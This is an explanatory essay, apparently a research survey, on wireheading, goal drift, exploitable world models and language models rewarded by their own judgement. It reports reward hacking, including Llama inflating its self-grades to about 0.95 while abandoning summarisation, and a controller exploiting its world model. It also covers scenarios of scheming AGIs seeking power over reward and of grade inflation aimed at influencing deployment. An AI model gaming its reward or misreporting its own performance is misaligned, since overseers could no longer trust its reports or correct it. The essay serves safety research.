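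This comparison with cocaine may be too reassuring. Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, point out that people attach value to abstract ideas, including the idea of a new pleasure, so someone who has enjoyed many new pleasures can be drawn to one they have never tried. An agent that generalises in this way might seek out wireheading without first trying it by accident. An untried action stays at 0 for the two-action robot because it stores a separate value for each action. That rule is much weaker for an agent that stores values for concepts.

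Byrnes sees a dilemma for designers. Training has to bring the agent's values closer to the reward function, since they start out random and useless. But if the predictors matched the reward in every situation, they would also give the highest value to overwriting the reward. Designers therefore need learning to stop partway, but an agent trying to keep its current values may sabotage the process that updates them.

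*Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?* (2025) leaves the dilemma unresolved. It presents a debate between an optimist and a pessimist about brain-like AI whose reward depends on outward events, such as a button press, and not on what the AI is thinking. The pessimist expects the AI to end up wanting either reward itself or the power to force people to provide it. The difference would matter little to the people concerned.

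### When the meaning of the goal drifts

In the cases so far, reward changed the agent's habits or desires. Learning can also change what the agent's concepts refer to, so that its goal stays the same in name but the success signal indicates something else. Herd and colleagues call this representation drift and distinguish it from motivation drift, in which the preferences themselves change, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. Their example of representation drift is a person who decides that cows count as pets and begins to protect them.

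Drift of this kind resembles the translation problem of judging future plans with a goal written for an older world model. The agent doesn't have to plan the change or be rewarded for it. Suppose the cleaning robot improves its world model by learning to predict camera images. Dirt under a rug and no dirt at all produce the same images, so a model with limited capacity may merge the two into one concept, and the robot's reward function may still treat that concept as "clean". The robot then registers success when it has swept the dirt under the rug. Its belief that the room is clean is false in the designer's sense of the word but true in its own, and more observations of the same kind won't correct it.

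Herd and colleagues separate drift from two deliberate changes, which they count as forms of wireheading. In motivation hacking, an agent edits its system of goals or rewards. In representation hacking, it changes its representation of the world so that its goals seem to be achieved. They imagine an agent that values cute, fluffy bunnies and decides to simulate them to avoid the work of looking after real ones. They add that an agent may get such results by choosing its surroundings or directing its attention. The robot that learned to skip the corners shows that attention can have this effect without any deliberate choice, so drifting and hacking are harder to distinguish than their definitions suggest.

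Their main conclusion is that the remedies conflict. Motivation drift happens because whatever predicts reward can become rewarding itself, as money does for people. Designers could prevent it by fixing the agent's goals and making the agent work out afresh how each action would affect them. But an agent with a fixed goal has nothing else to guide it when its concepts shift. An agent with the fixed goal of making people happy might start with conventional methods and later conclude that forcibly giving them heroin would work better.

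Human values seem to survive such shifts because value spreads from one concept to others associated with it. Herd and colleagues give the example of a Christian who loses their faith but still thinks it worthwhile to help the poor. Helping the poor began as a way to follow God's word, came to be valued for itself through that association, and no longer needs the original reason. An AI whose values spread in this way would be less vulnerable to a change in any single concept. But value would also spread from real bunnies to simulated ones, since a simulation can resemble the real thing in almost every respect, and to the concept of reward, as in Byrnes's account.

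| Design | Motivation drift | Representation drift | Hacking of motivations or representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values spread by association, as in people | Likely | Much reduced | A serious risk |
| Fixed goals, with the consequences of every action worked out | Prevented | Potentially catastrophic | Reduced, if the goals also exclude simulated success |

These judgements come from reasoning and comparisons with people, and no experiment in the paper measures the size of any of the risks. The case of the lost faith shows that some people can keep their values after losing the justification for them, but it gives little idea of how often this would happen in an artificial agent that learns much faster and has a different mixture of drives.

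Limited computation is another reason an agent's goals may not stay fixed. Herd and colleagues note that predicting consequences takes far more computation than relying on learned habits, and that people seem to do it for only some of their decisions. An agent also has to choose which lines of thought to pursue, and it could hardly predict the consequences of every thought before having it. They suggest letting habit select the agent's thoughts, but requiring a full prediction of the consequences for actions such as editing its own motivations.

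The compromise would guard against a planned decision to tamper, but the kind of learning that taught the robot to skip the corners would still shape the agent's attention. If thoughts that reveal a failure tend to lower the agent's estimate of success, training may make them less frequent. The agent would then check each action carefully, but using a picture of the world that already lacked some evidence of failure because of its learned habits.

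## How can a learned world model come to predict success that will not happen?

The robot that learned to skip the corners relied on mapping software that already treated unseen corners as clean. Every learned world model contains errors, and an agent that plans with one can come to expect a success that will not happen. This can happen with a fixed model, when a planner searches for a good plan and settles on one that the model overestimates. It can also happen when optimizing for success changes the model itself, so that it predicts good outcomes with a higher probability than the evidence warrants. Freezing the model prevents only the second problem, because the planner can still find plans that the frozen model overestimates.

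### How a planner finds the errors

Suppose the cleaning robot's world model predicts how much of a 100-square-metre floor each plan will clean. Every plan would really clean 50 square metres, but each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. If the robot chooses the plan with the highest prediction, that prediction will average about 57.7 square metres when it compares 10 plans, 62.5 when it compares 100, and 66.2 when it compares 1,000, but the robot will still clean only 50. Comparing more plans therefore makes the robot more overconfident, even though the model isn't biased towards success.

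Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it by analogy with Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. The reward function is now correct, and the comparison is between the true dynamics T, meaning the probabilities of what follows each action, and the learned dynamics T′. The pair is exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

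J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π),

where J is again a policy's expected total reward, here under the dynamics in the subscript. In other words, π is better in reality, but π′ looks better in the model.

The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the agent can freely vary its action probabilities, even within a small range. The only exceptions are a model that ranks all policies correctly and the trivial case in which one version of the dynamics gives every policy the same value. The proof is based on small changes to a policy. If some change raises the expected reward under T′ and lowers it under T, the policies before and after the change are an exploiting pair. If no small change to any policy does this, the two versions must rank all policies alike. The result still holds if the agent is limited to nearly optimal policies.

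Useful unhackable proxy reward functions exist for almost any finite set of policies, but the paper shows that the same conditions don't guarantee a useful unexploitable world model.

A reversed pair may be harmless if the difference is tiny, so the paper also asks how far ahead an agent can plan before large reversals become possible. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any event that could follow an action, and let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. The model and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions as long as the agent's effective horizon is no longer than

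H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. For ε = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of δ = 1% then allows a horizon of 11 steps, and a horizon of 101 steps requires an error of 0.01%. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a particular model may be safe for longer.

### Fireballs that never came

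The best-known demonstration is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). They used a game in which monsters shoot fireballs at the agent, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. From 10,000 games of random play, their world model learned to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this predicted game, which they called a dream, and tested it in the real game.

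In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the dream from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the world model's entire internal memory, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the model.

They could make the dream less predictable by raising a setting called the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks among possible next frames. They trained controllers at five temperatures:

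| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature the monsters in the dream never fired, whatever the controller did. The controller therefore learned nothing about dodging, and in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which averaged 210. Randomness made the dream's errors harder to exploit, but too much made the dream too difficult to learn from. Finding the best temperature required playing the real game, because the controller with the highest dream score did worst there.

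The controller steered the world model into situations where its predictions were wrong, without rewriting it. An engineer who inspected those predictions would have found a forecast of long survival and no sign of the coming failure. In this respect the agent resembles one whose beliefs have become false, although it neither corrupted a belief nor aimed to deceive itself.

### Imagined and real success in recent systems

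Much larger gaps can arise when the training data contain no failures. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators that researchers rebuilt from 10,000 rows of recorded data on a walking robot, none showing a fall. Policies trained in the single-network versions fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes. When the researchers ran the same policies under physics instead of the learned simulator, the robot fell in all 80 episodes.

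The simulators had been accurate on recordings held out from training. But the failed policies' imagined states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a reference policy. Even when given the true history, the simulators predicted an imminent real fall in at most 12% of cases.

In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) tracked a similar failure during training. He trained a policy to control a team of five heroes in a battle game, using only imagined episodes of 1,400 time steps, and tested it in the real game after every update. In two runs the policy reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. This happened repeatedly, and a lower learning rate didn't prevent it.

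Nothing that Kieto measured inside the dream revealed the collapse. The imagined reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, and no other imagined measure correlated much more strongly. Real kills and deaths had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82 with real wins. The policy was learning to avoid fights because the dream penalised deaths and gave too much reward for gaining experience safely.

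The world model predicted about the right number of fallen towers on its original data, but 1.79 times the real number on games played by the final policy. Kieto then retrained it continuously on the policy's newest real games, which reduced the ratio to 1.16. To measure the effect on real games, he trained the same starting policy in frozen copies of the old and new models. The policies trained in the old model won 49.0% of real games, and those trained in the new one won 58.2%.

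His full method also removed the penalty for deaths and added one for departing from the policy that had done best in real games. The final policy won 70.2% of its games. These figures cover only one side of a lopsided game, since neither the policy nor the standard opponent ever won from the other side. He did not repeat the main training runs with different random seeds. The result shows that a policy can learn from long imagined episodes, but in this case it needed constant checks against real games, and the project used about 46,000 of them.

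A model's errors can affect how a policy plays as well as how often it wins. Heroes in Kieto's retrained model died less than half as often as they should have, and the policy took too many risks in the real game, losing 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. The model almost never reproduced the ability to stun an opponent, and the policy rarely used stuns to set up a kill. Kieto says he is inferring that the model's errors caused this behavior, since he didn't test it by changing one feature of the model and observing the effect on play. An earlier version of the policy already played in much the same way.

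### Models that expect success

A planner's search can make an unbiased model look optimistic, but many robot world models are already optimistic before the search. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of such models, gives an example in which a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a video of the robot lifting it cleanly. The paper attributes this to training data made up mostly of successes, so the model tends to complete a familiar pattern.

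In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this optimism on simulated tasks. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the robot's grip, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. A released world model, after further training on its official data, gave about 80% of 484 verified failures a success value above 0.5. It was also no better than chance at ranking successes above failures.

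Further training on the verified failures and successes reduced the 80% to between 30% and 43% across four models. In the model examined most closely, the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure rose from 0.495 to 0.743, but false alarms on successful attempts also rose, from 31% to 38%. On a physical robot arm, a related measure of optimism fell from 90% to 33%.

A model can stop overpredicting success without learning to tell success from failure. On one set of tasks, Xu and colleagues' models rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but also rated about 99% of successes as failures. Better predictions didn't make the robot more capable, possibly because there was little room to improve. Its average success rate was 96.6% with the repaired model and 96.8% with the comparison model.

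*DreamTrue* (2026) found a similar bias in a model used to estimate the success rates of robot policies. The baseline model showed completed tasks after failed grasps, so it overrated weak policies most. A version trained on alternative actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

Not every world model overestimates success. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared predicted and simulated success for eight robot policies and found an average gap of only 2.8 points. A rival model underestimated the success of the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points. But all eight policies were frozen before the test, and none had been optimised against the model used to evaluate it. Kieto's model also looked accurate until his policy had trained in it, so accuracy on frozen policies is weak evidence that a model will stay accurate when a policy is optimised against it.

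### Making errors harder to exploit

One family of remedies makes an agent avoid plans whose results are uncertain. Engineers can train several world models, called an ensemble, on the same data and compare their predictions. Suppose five models predict that a cleaning robot will clean 60, 61, 59, 60 and 60 square metres with a familiar plan, and 95, 40, 90, 35 and 80 with an unusual one. The unusual plan has the higher average, 68 against 60. If the robot subtracts the standard deviation of the predictions as a penalty, the familiar plan scores 59.4 and the unusual one 42.6, so the robot chooses the familiar plan.

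*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a method with a harsher penalty, called MOReL. When the model is too uncertain about what an action will do, MOReL replaces the prediction with a bad state that the agent cannot leave. MOReL works offline, from a fixed set of records, so it gets no new experience that could correct the model.

These methods fail when the models share an error. Five simulators trained without examples of falls may agree closely that the robot will stay upright. In the audit of legged-robot simulators, researchers rebuilt one with five separate prediction heads, a common way to form an ensemble within one network. One policy trained in it fell in every episode, and another avoided falling by standing still. The rebuilt simulator went to the opposite extreme, predicting a fall by about step 17 in every imagined episode.

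Engineers can also make a model deliberately pessimistic. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards predictions in which the task goes badly. This catches more failures but also flags some attempts that succeeded. The paper argues that some of these attempts were risky and succeeded by luck, so not all of these flags are false alarms.

Another approach is to limit how long the agent relies on predictions without checking them. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), an agent planned over a short horizon and replanned at every step from the latest real observation. On the one task where the researchers compared predicted and actual rewards, the two differed little, which suggests that the agent was not exploiting its model.

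Shorter planning horizons don't always work better. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), an agent that received only the first observation and then planned from its own predictions succeeded in 23% of episodes when it planned five steps ahead and in 36% when it planned thirty steps ahead. When it also received the real outcome of each step, these rates rose to 30% and 52%. A five-step plan may be too short to reach the goal. Without feedback, the agent also could not detect a failure, because it started each new plan from its own prediction.

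*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines short predictions with fresh data. It trains robot policies inside a video world model, but starts many imagined episodes near the decisive moment of a task, such as a grasp that the current policy tends to miss. The model then has fewer frames in which to drift towards an imaginary success. After the policy improves, WoVR refines the model using recordings of the policy's new behaviour. In simulated tests, this raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5% for policies initially trained on one demonstration per task. An earlier method that trained policies inside a world model reached 50.9% with the same number of recorded episodes. The two methods also used different video models, so we can't credit the whole difference to the precautions against false success.

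### When an agent assumes that it has succeeded

In all these cases the planner took the model as given. An agent's method of choosing actions can also distort the model's predictions, and a mathematical approach called control as inference shows how. Levine (2018) gives the derivation in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*.

Control as inference treats a decision as a question about probability. The agent supposes that it has succeeded and works out which actions it probably took. For each time step t, the method introduces a variable Oₜ that equals 1 if the step was a success. The chance of this depends on the reward r for the state sₜ and action aₜ:

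P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)).

A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them ensures this without changing the choices. If the agent then assumes success at every step, the probability of a whole sequence τ of states and actions becomes

P(τ | success) ∝ P(τ) × exp(total reward of τ).

When each action has only one possible outcome, this works well, and the sequence with the highest reward becomes the most probable. But if outcomes depend on chance, τ includes those chance outcomes as well as the agent's actions, so assuming success also makes lucky outcomes more probable.

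Suppose an agent can take a safe action that pays 1, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Before it assumes success, it treats the two actions as equally likely. The safe action has a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72. The gamble's weight is the average over its two outcomes:

0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99 × e⁰ ≈ 220.26 + 0.99 = 221.25.

The agent therefore gambles with probability 221.25 / (221.25 + 2.72) ≈ 0.988. Winning contributes 220.26 of the gamble's total weight of 221.25, so the inferred chance of a win is about 0.996.

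Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed, so that only the choice of action can change. The gamble's weight then depends on its true average reward, 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and equals e^0.1 ≈ 1.11.

| | Beliefs about dynamics may shift | Dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the safe action | 0.012 | 0.711 |
| Chance of choosing the gamble | 0.988 | 0.289 |
| Believed chance that the gamble wins | 0.996 | 0.01 |
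| Average reward the agent expects | 9.85 | 0.74 |
| Average reward it receives | 0.11 | 0.74 |

The corrected agent still gambles fairly often because the method also favours variety in its actions. Making every reward ten times larger reduces the relative weight of variety and raises the corrected agent's chance of choosing the safe action above 0.999. The uncorrected agent would do worse with the same change, gambling almost every time.

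The figure of 0.996 is the correct probability that a gamble was won given that the agent succeeded, but it is an error to use it to forecast whether a gamble will be won. The true figure of 0.01 is still in the calculation, where an engineer could find it, but an agent that planned its next steps with the inferred dynamics would act on a false belief.

Levine explains the error as an assumption that the agent can influence chance, subject to a penalty that grows as its version of the dynamics departs from the true one. In the example, believing that the chance of winning is 0.996 raises the expected reward from 0.1 to about 9.96. The penalty for this belief, measured by the KL divergence between the believed and true probabilities, is about 4.56. The gamble therefore scores 5.40, well above the safe action's 1. A false belief can raise the score because the penalty is in the same units as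 reward, so a large enough prize outweighs it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same shift towards favourable outcomes under exact inference. Fixing the dynamics removes the shift, but this assumes the agent knows them. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) considers an agent that must learn to control an unknown system, and criticises the popular form of control as inference from that standpoint. It presents K-learning as an alternative, which modifies the method to address the statistical problem of learning the system.

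### Blocking the gradient

Ordinary training can bend a model without asking the agent to assume success. Suppose one number in the cleaning robot's model, w, is the share of stains that mopping removes, and the true share is 0.3. If engineers train the model only to predict accurately, they minimise (w − 0.3)², and w settles at 0.3. Now suppose the same training step also adjusts w to increase the predicted reward. It might then minimise

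(w − 0.3)² − 0.4w,

which is lowest at w = 0.5. The robot expects to remove half the stains, although no observation supports this.

The remedy is to stop the gradient used to improve the policy, which gives the adjustment for each parameter, from changing the world model. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that engineers can hold the model's parameters fixed while using derivatives through the model to improve the policy. The robot can then learn that mopping more would help, but it can't make mopping look more effective, because only prediction error determines w.

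Blocking the gradient is the practical counterpart of Levine's fixed dynamics, and it has the same limit. It prevents the pursuit of reward from shaping the model, but a policy can still exploit the model's errors. The controller that made fireballs vanish did so without any influence on its world model's parameters.

### Asking a sequence model for a high return

Some agents learn from records of past behaviour by predicting which action came next, given the situation and the total reward, or return, that followed. An operator then gives such a sequence model a high return as its target, which is another way of assuming success. The model produces the actions that went with that return in the records.

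For example, a training set might contain 1,000 records of the safe action, which always returned 1, and 1,000 of the gamble, which returned 10 on 10 occasions and 0 on the other 990. If the operator asks for a return of 10, every matching record is of the gamble, so the agent gambles and receives 0.1 on average. If the operator asks for 1, every matching record is of the safe action, so the agent chooses it and receives 1.

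A model that also predicts outcomes would forecast a win with certainty after a request for a return of 10, because every gamble that returned 10 was a win. More records of the same kind would not help, because every return of 10 in them would also follow a gamble.

The problem disappears when outcomes don't depend on chance, because the records then show what each action reliably produces. When they do, engineers can label each record with the average return for its situation and action instead of the return that happened to follow. All the gambles would then have the label 0.1 and the safe actions the label 1, so asking for the highest label would select the safe action. This method requires enough records to estimate the averages.

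### Changing the world or changing the belief

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, also treats action as a form of inference. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems and AI alignment, explains the theory in Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. He says that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error in those predictions, either by revising its beliefs or by acting to make the predictions come true.

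Kulveit's example is a person who predicts that they will soon be holding a cup of tea. Their hand is empty, so the prediction is wrong. They could conclude that they won't be holding a cup, or they could pick one up. To act, the brain infers the most likely position of the muscles, given that the hand is holding the cup. This has the same form as inferring which action an agent took, given that it succeeded, so it needs the same safeguard. The brain may use the assumption to guide the muscles, but must not treat it as evidence that there is a cup within reach.

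Filan raises the problem that a person who predicts they will see a cup could reduce the prediction error by looking at a picture of one. This would work if the prediction covered only vision. If it also covered the position of the hand and the weight of the cup, the picture would leave those errors in place. But an agent that could falsify all the relevant sensory inputs at once could still satisfy the prediction without a cup.

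The agent must also not give up its goals whenever they are unmet. Active inference prevents this with fixed priors, which are expectations that experience cannot revise. Kulveit gives the example of a brain that expects a body temperature of 37°C when the body has cooled to 35°C. If the expectation were an ordinary belief, it would move to 35°C, and the error would disappear while the person stayed cold. Because the expectation is fixed, the error lasts until the body warms up.

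A fixed prior is therefore more like a goal than a belief, and Kulveit finds the name unfortunate. The agent can judge its present temperature accurately only if it also keeps a separate estimate that evidence can change. If a single number served as both target and estimate, fixing it would make the agent permanently certain that it was warm. Even if the two were separate, the agent could reduce the error by heating its temperature sensor instead of its body.

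Kulveit says that the claim that brains predict their sensory inputs is fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but that its extension to action is disputed and the mathematics is unfinished. The theory clearly explains how an agent could confuse wanting with believing, but it isn't established as a description of how brains choose actions.

### The dark room

A standard objection to this theory is that an agent trying to minimise prediction error should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would surprise the agent, yet real animals don't do this. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent does something similar when it programs its delusion box to output only zeros.

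Kulveit accepts the premise for an agent with no built-in preferences. Such an agent would explore enough to understand where its inputs come from, but by default it would try to make its surroundings more predictable. An animal, however, has fixed priors that it will be fed and warm. In a dark room, its prediction error grows as it gets hungry and cold, even though what it sees is predictable.

On Kulveit's account, evolution could supply such expectations because older control systems already regulated things like temperature and food. The predictive brain then learned how to satisfy those expectations in a complicated world. Genes don't need to specify sweaters, for example, because someone who has learned that they wear a sweater in cold weather will predict having one on, and this prediction leads them to pick one up before going out.

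The reply explains why animals leave dark rooms by adding fixed expectations, which act as goals but don't come from the principle of minimising prediction error. An artificial agent's designers would have to choose these expectations. If they chose "the camera shows a clean floor", the cleaning robot would leave the dark room, but a photograph of a clean floor would also meet that expectation.

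## What happens when a language model's own judgement is its reward?

The errors in the last section were mostly in world models. When a language model grades its own answers, it depends on its self-model instead, because the grade is an estimate of its own correctness. Developers already use such estimates in training. In a method called Constitutional AI, for example, a model's critiques of its own answers help produce its training data. If the grade becomes the reward, the model can get more reward either by answering better or by giving the same answers higher grades.

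### When inflating the grade pays

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting give a formal condition under which manipulating the measure beats doing the task. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action always produces an observed reward of 1 and is available in every state, while no honest action earns more than r_task on average, which is less than 1. An agent that manipulates the measure at every step receives

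1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ),

where γ again discounts later rewards. No policy can do better. If the agent acts honestly once and behaves optimally afterwards, it receives at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). Honesty therefore costs it at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r_task + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r_task.

The terms in γ cancel, so a patient agent has the same reason to manipulate as an impatient one. If honest summaries earn 0.2 on average, the agent gives up at least 0.8 in reward with each honest step.

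A model that grades itself meets this condition easily. It outputs an answer and a grade, the grade is its reward, and it can write a grade of 1 after any answer, including nonsense. Because the reward is then the same whether the answer is good or bad, the model has no incentive to keep doing the task well, but no incentive to abandon it either. The proof also describes the best policy, which training may not find.

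### Grades and accuracy in three tasks

Africa and Ting tested this on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with about 8 and 7 billion parameters. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, solve single-digit arithmetic problems, or summarise news articles in one sentence. For the summaries, "accuracy" meant a ROUGE score, which measures how far the wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

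- **Control:** the model only answers, and its reward is its accuracy.
- **Honest:** the model answers and then grades itself, but its reward is still its accuracy.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answers and grades itself in the same way, and its reward is the grade.

Because the last two conditions use the same prompts, any difference between them comes from the grade's control over the reward.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy:

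| Task | Inflation when the grade is the reward | Inflation when the reward ignores the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | About 0.92 | About 0.55 |
| Film reviews | About 0.20 | Near zero or negative |
| Arithmetic | Positive, but at most 0.25 for Mistral | Near zero or negative |

Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic was 0.75, and a grade can't exceed 1, so its average grade could exceed its accuracy by at most 0.25. Mistral learned to do the task while also inflating its grades, which is consistent with the proof, whereas Llama mostly abandoned the task.

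Africa and Ting suggest that summarisation was worst because it is ambiguous, so honest work has a low expected reward and the model learns to give itself full marks earlier in training. But lower scores also leave more room for inflation, which explains part of the difference. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grade by at most 0.20, whereas one that scores 0.05 on summaries can inflate it by 0.95. Even a good summary may get a low ROUGE score, since there are many ways to word it. Llama's drop in accuracy from 0.20 to 0.05 is therefore better evidence of harm than the size of the inflation.

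Even with the grade removed from the reward, the model inflated its grades on summaries by 0.55. The Honest condition did not reward accurate grading, so a model that started out grading generously could keep doing so. Some of the inflation may also come from a difference in standards, since a summary that scores 0.20 for overlapping words might reasonably deserve a 0.75 for quality. The gap was absent on the two tasks with clear right answers, which fits this explanation.

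Both models are small, and writing a high number is about the simplest way to tamper with a measure. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly. They also warn, without testing it, that a model aware of its situation could inflate its grades even when the grades don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it.

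### Confidence and agreement as rewards

A model's output contains signs of certainty even when the model writes no grade. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, in its vocabulary. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces a training method called Intuitor, whose only reward is self-certainty. This measures how far the probabilities p(v) are from being equal:

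c = −(1/n) × Σ_v log(n × p(v)),

where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give c = 0. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, c is about 0.43. If the split is 0.97 and 0.01 each, c is about 2.08. Intuitor samples several responses to a question, averages c over the tokens of each response, and reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. Nothing checks whether an answer is right.

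Other methods reward low entropy, meaning probability concentrated on few tokens, or a high probability for the whole response. Another approach rewards agreement among a model's own samples. In test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*, 2025), a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the correct answers. It answers each question many times, and every response that matches the most common answer earns a reward of 1. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), this should help as long as the majority answer is more likely to be correct than a single answer.

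### How a majority becomes unanimous

Suppose that a model answers a question with A 40% of the time, B 35% of the time and C 25% of the time, and that B is correct. With enough samples, A wins the vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens if each round of training runs to its optimum, with a penalty for departing from the previous version of the model. Training multiplies the probability of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the multiplier is 2, the share of A after one round is

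(0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6) ≈ 0.571.

Repeating the calculation gives:

| Rounds of training | A (wrong, rewarded) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 9.2% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 99.85% | 0.09% | 0.06% |

The average reward equals the share of answers that are A, so it rises from 0.40 to almost 1 while accuracy falls from 35% to almost zero. If A is the correct answer instead, the same training raises accuracy from 40% to almost 100%. The rewards are identical in both cases, so an engineer who watched only the reward could not tell them apart.

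He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100% if the majority never changes and every update increases its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues observed the same pattern on four maths problems. The most common answer to each problem rose from 7–15% of the samples to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

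They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using an entropy reward. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the model's original preference, whether right or wrong. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

Taking more samples can't correct a majority vote when the model favours the wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the error due to a small sample from the error due to the model's own bias. If there are only two possible answers and the model is right 45% of the time, a majority of 11 samples is right about 37% of the time, falling to about 16% for 101 samples and below 0.1% for 1,001. The larger vote is less likely to be right by luck. Without outside information, a decisive majority looks equally reliable whether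 it is right or wrong.

### Why training can still help

Training a model on its own majority vote can make its single answers more accurate than the original vote, so the model can learn more than the vote already contained. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition. Before training, a majority vote over 1,024 samples gave the right answer on 50.8% of the problems. After training, 68.1% of the model's single answers were right. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%.

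The gains also appear on problems outside the training set. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, compared methods on 12 tests of mathematics and science:

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| Self-certainty | 34.5% | 24.9% |
| Majority vote | 35.6% | 27.1% |
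| Correct answers | 36.1% | 27.6% |

On the Qwen model, both internal rewards recovered most of the benefit of correct answers. But for these rewards, Lu and colleagues reported results from the version of the model that did best on a validation set during training. Choosing that version required some correct answers, even though computing the rewards did not.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how training on partly wrong votes can improve a model. The example with A, B and C treats one question in isolation, but real training adds up the adjustments from many questions and applies the total to parameters they all share. Wilson and colleagues found that, at practical batch sizes, a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The effect of wrong votes therefore depends on whether the errors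 from different questions push the parameters in the same direction.

Independent errors tend to cancel. If G is the update that correct labels would produce, and someone flips a random fraction ε of the rewards, the expected update is

(1 − 2ε) × G.

Flipping 30% of the rewards at random shrinks the expected update to 40% of its size but leaves its direction unchanged. When Wilson and colleagues instead flipped the same fraction by marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the update no longer pointed in its original direction.

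Errors in majority votes behaved much like random errors. In one model's first batch of 256 questions, the majority answer was wrong on 76. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still raised expected accuracy on 82% of those 76, because of the other questions in the batch.

Errors in a model's judgement of its own answers don't always cancel out. The model may apply one misconception to many questions, or train on the same questions until the errors accumulate. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison, training with correct answers still ended with better results than training on the model's own judgement, although the two kinds of update pointed in the same direction at every stage they examined.

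### Why longer training fails

He et al. trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems. Rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority vote at first worked as well as or better than rewarding correct answers, but later accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They also tuned the settings for five internal rewards, and nearly all the runs eventually deteriorated. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

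How the model collapses depends on the reward. Rewarding the probability of a whole response favours short responses, because that probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of about 0.35, and one of 100 tokens about 0.00003. Rewarding low average entropy per token removes this advantage, but a model can then raise its score by padding its response with predictable repetition. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty as the reward declined more gradually in this comparison.

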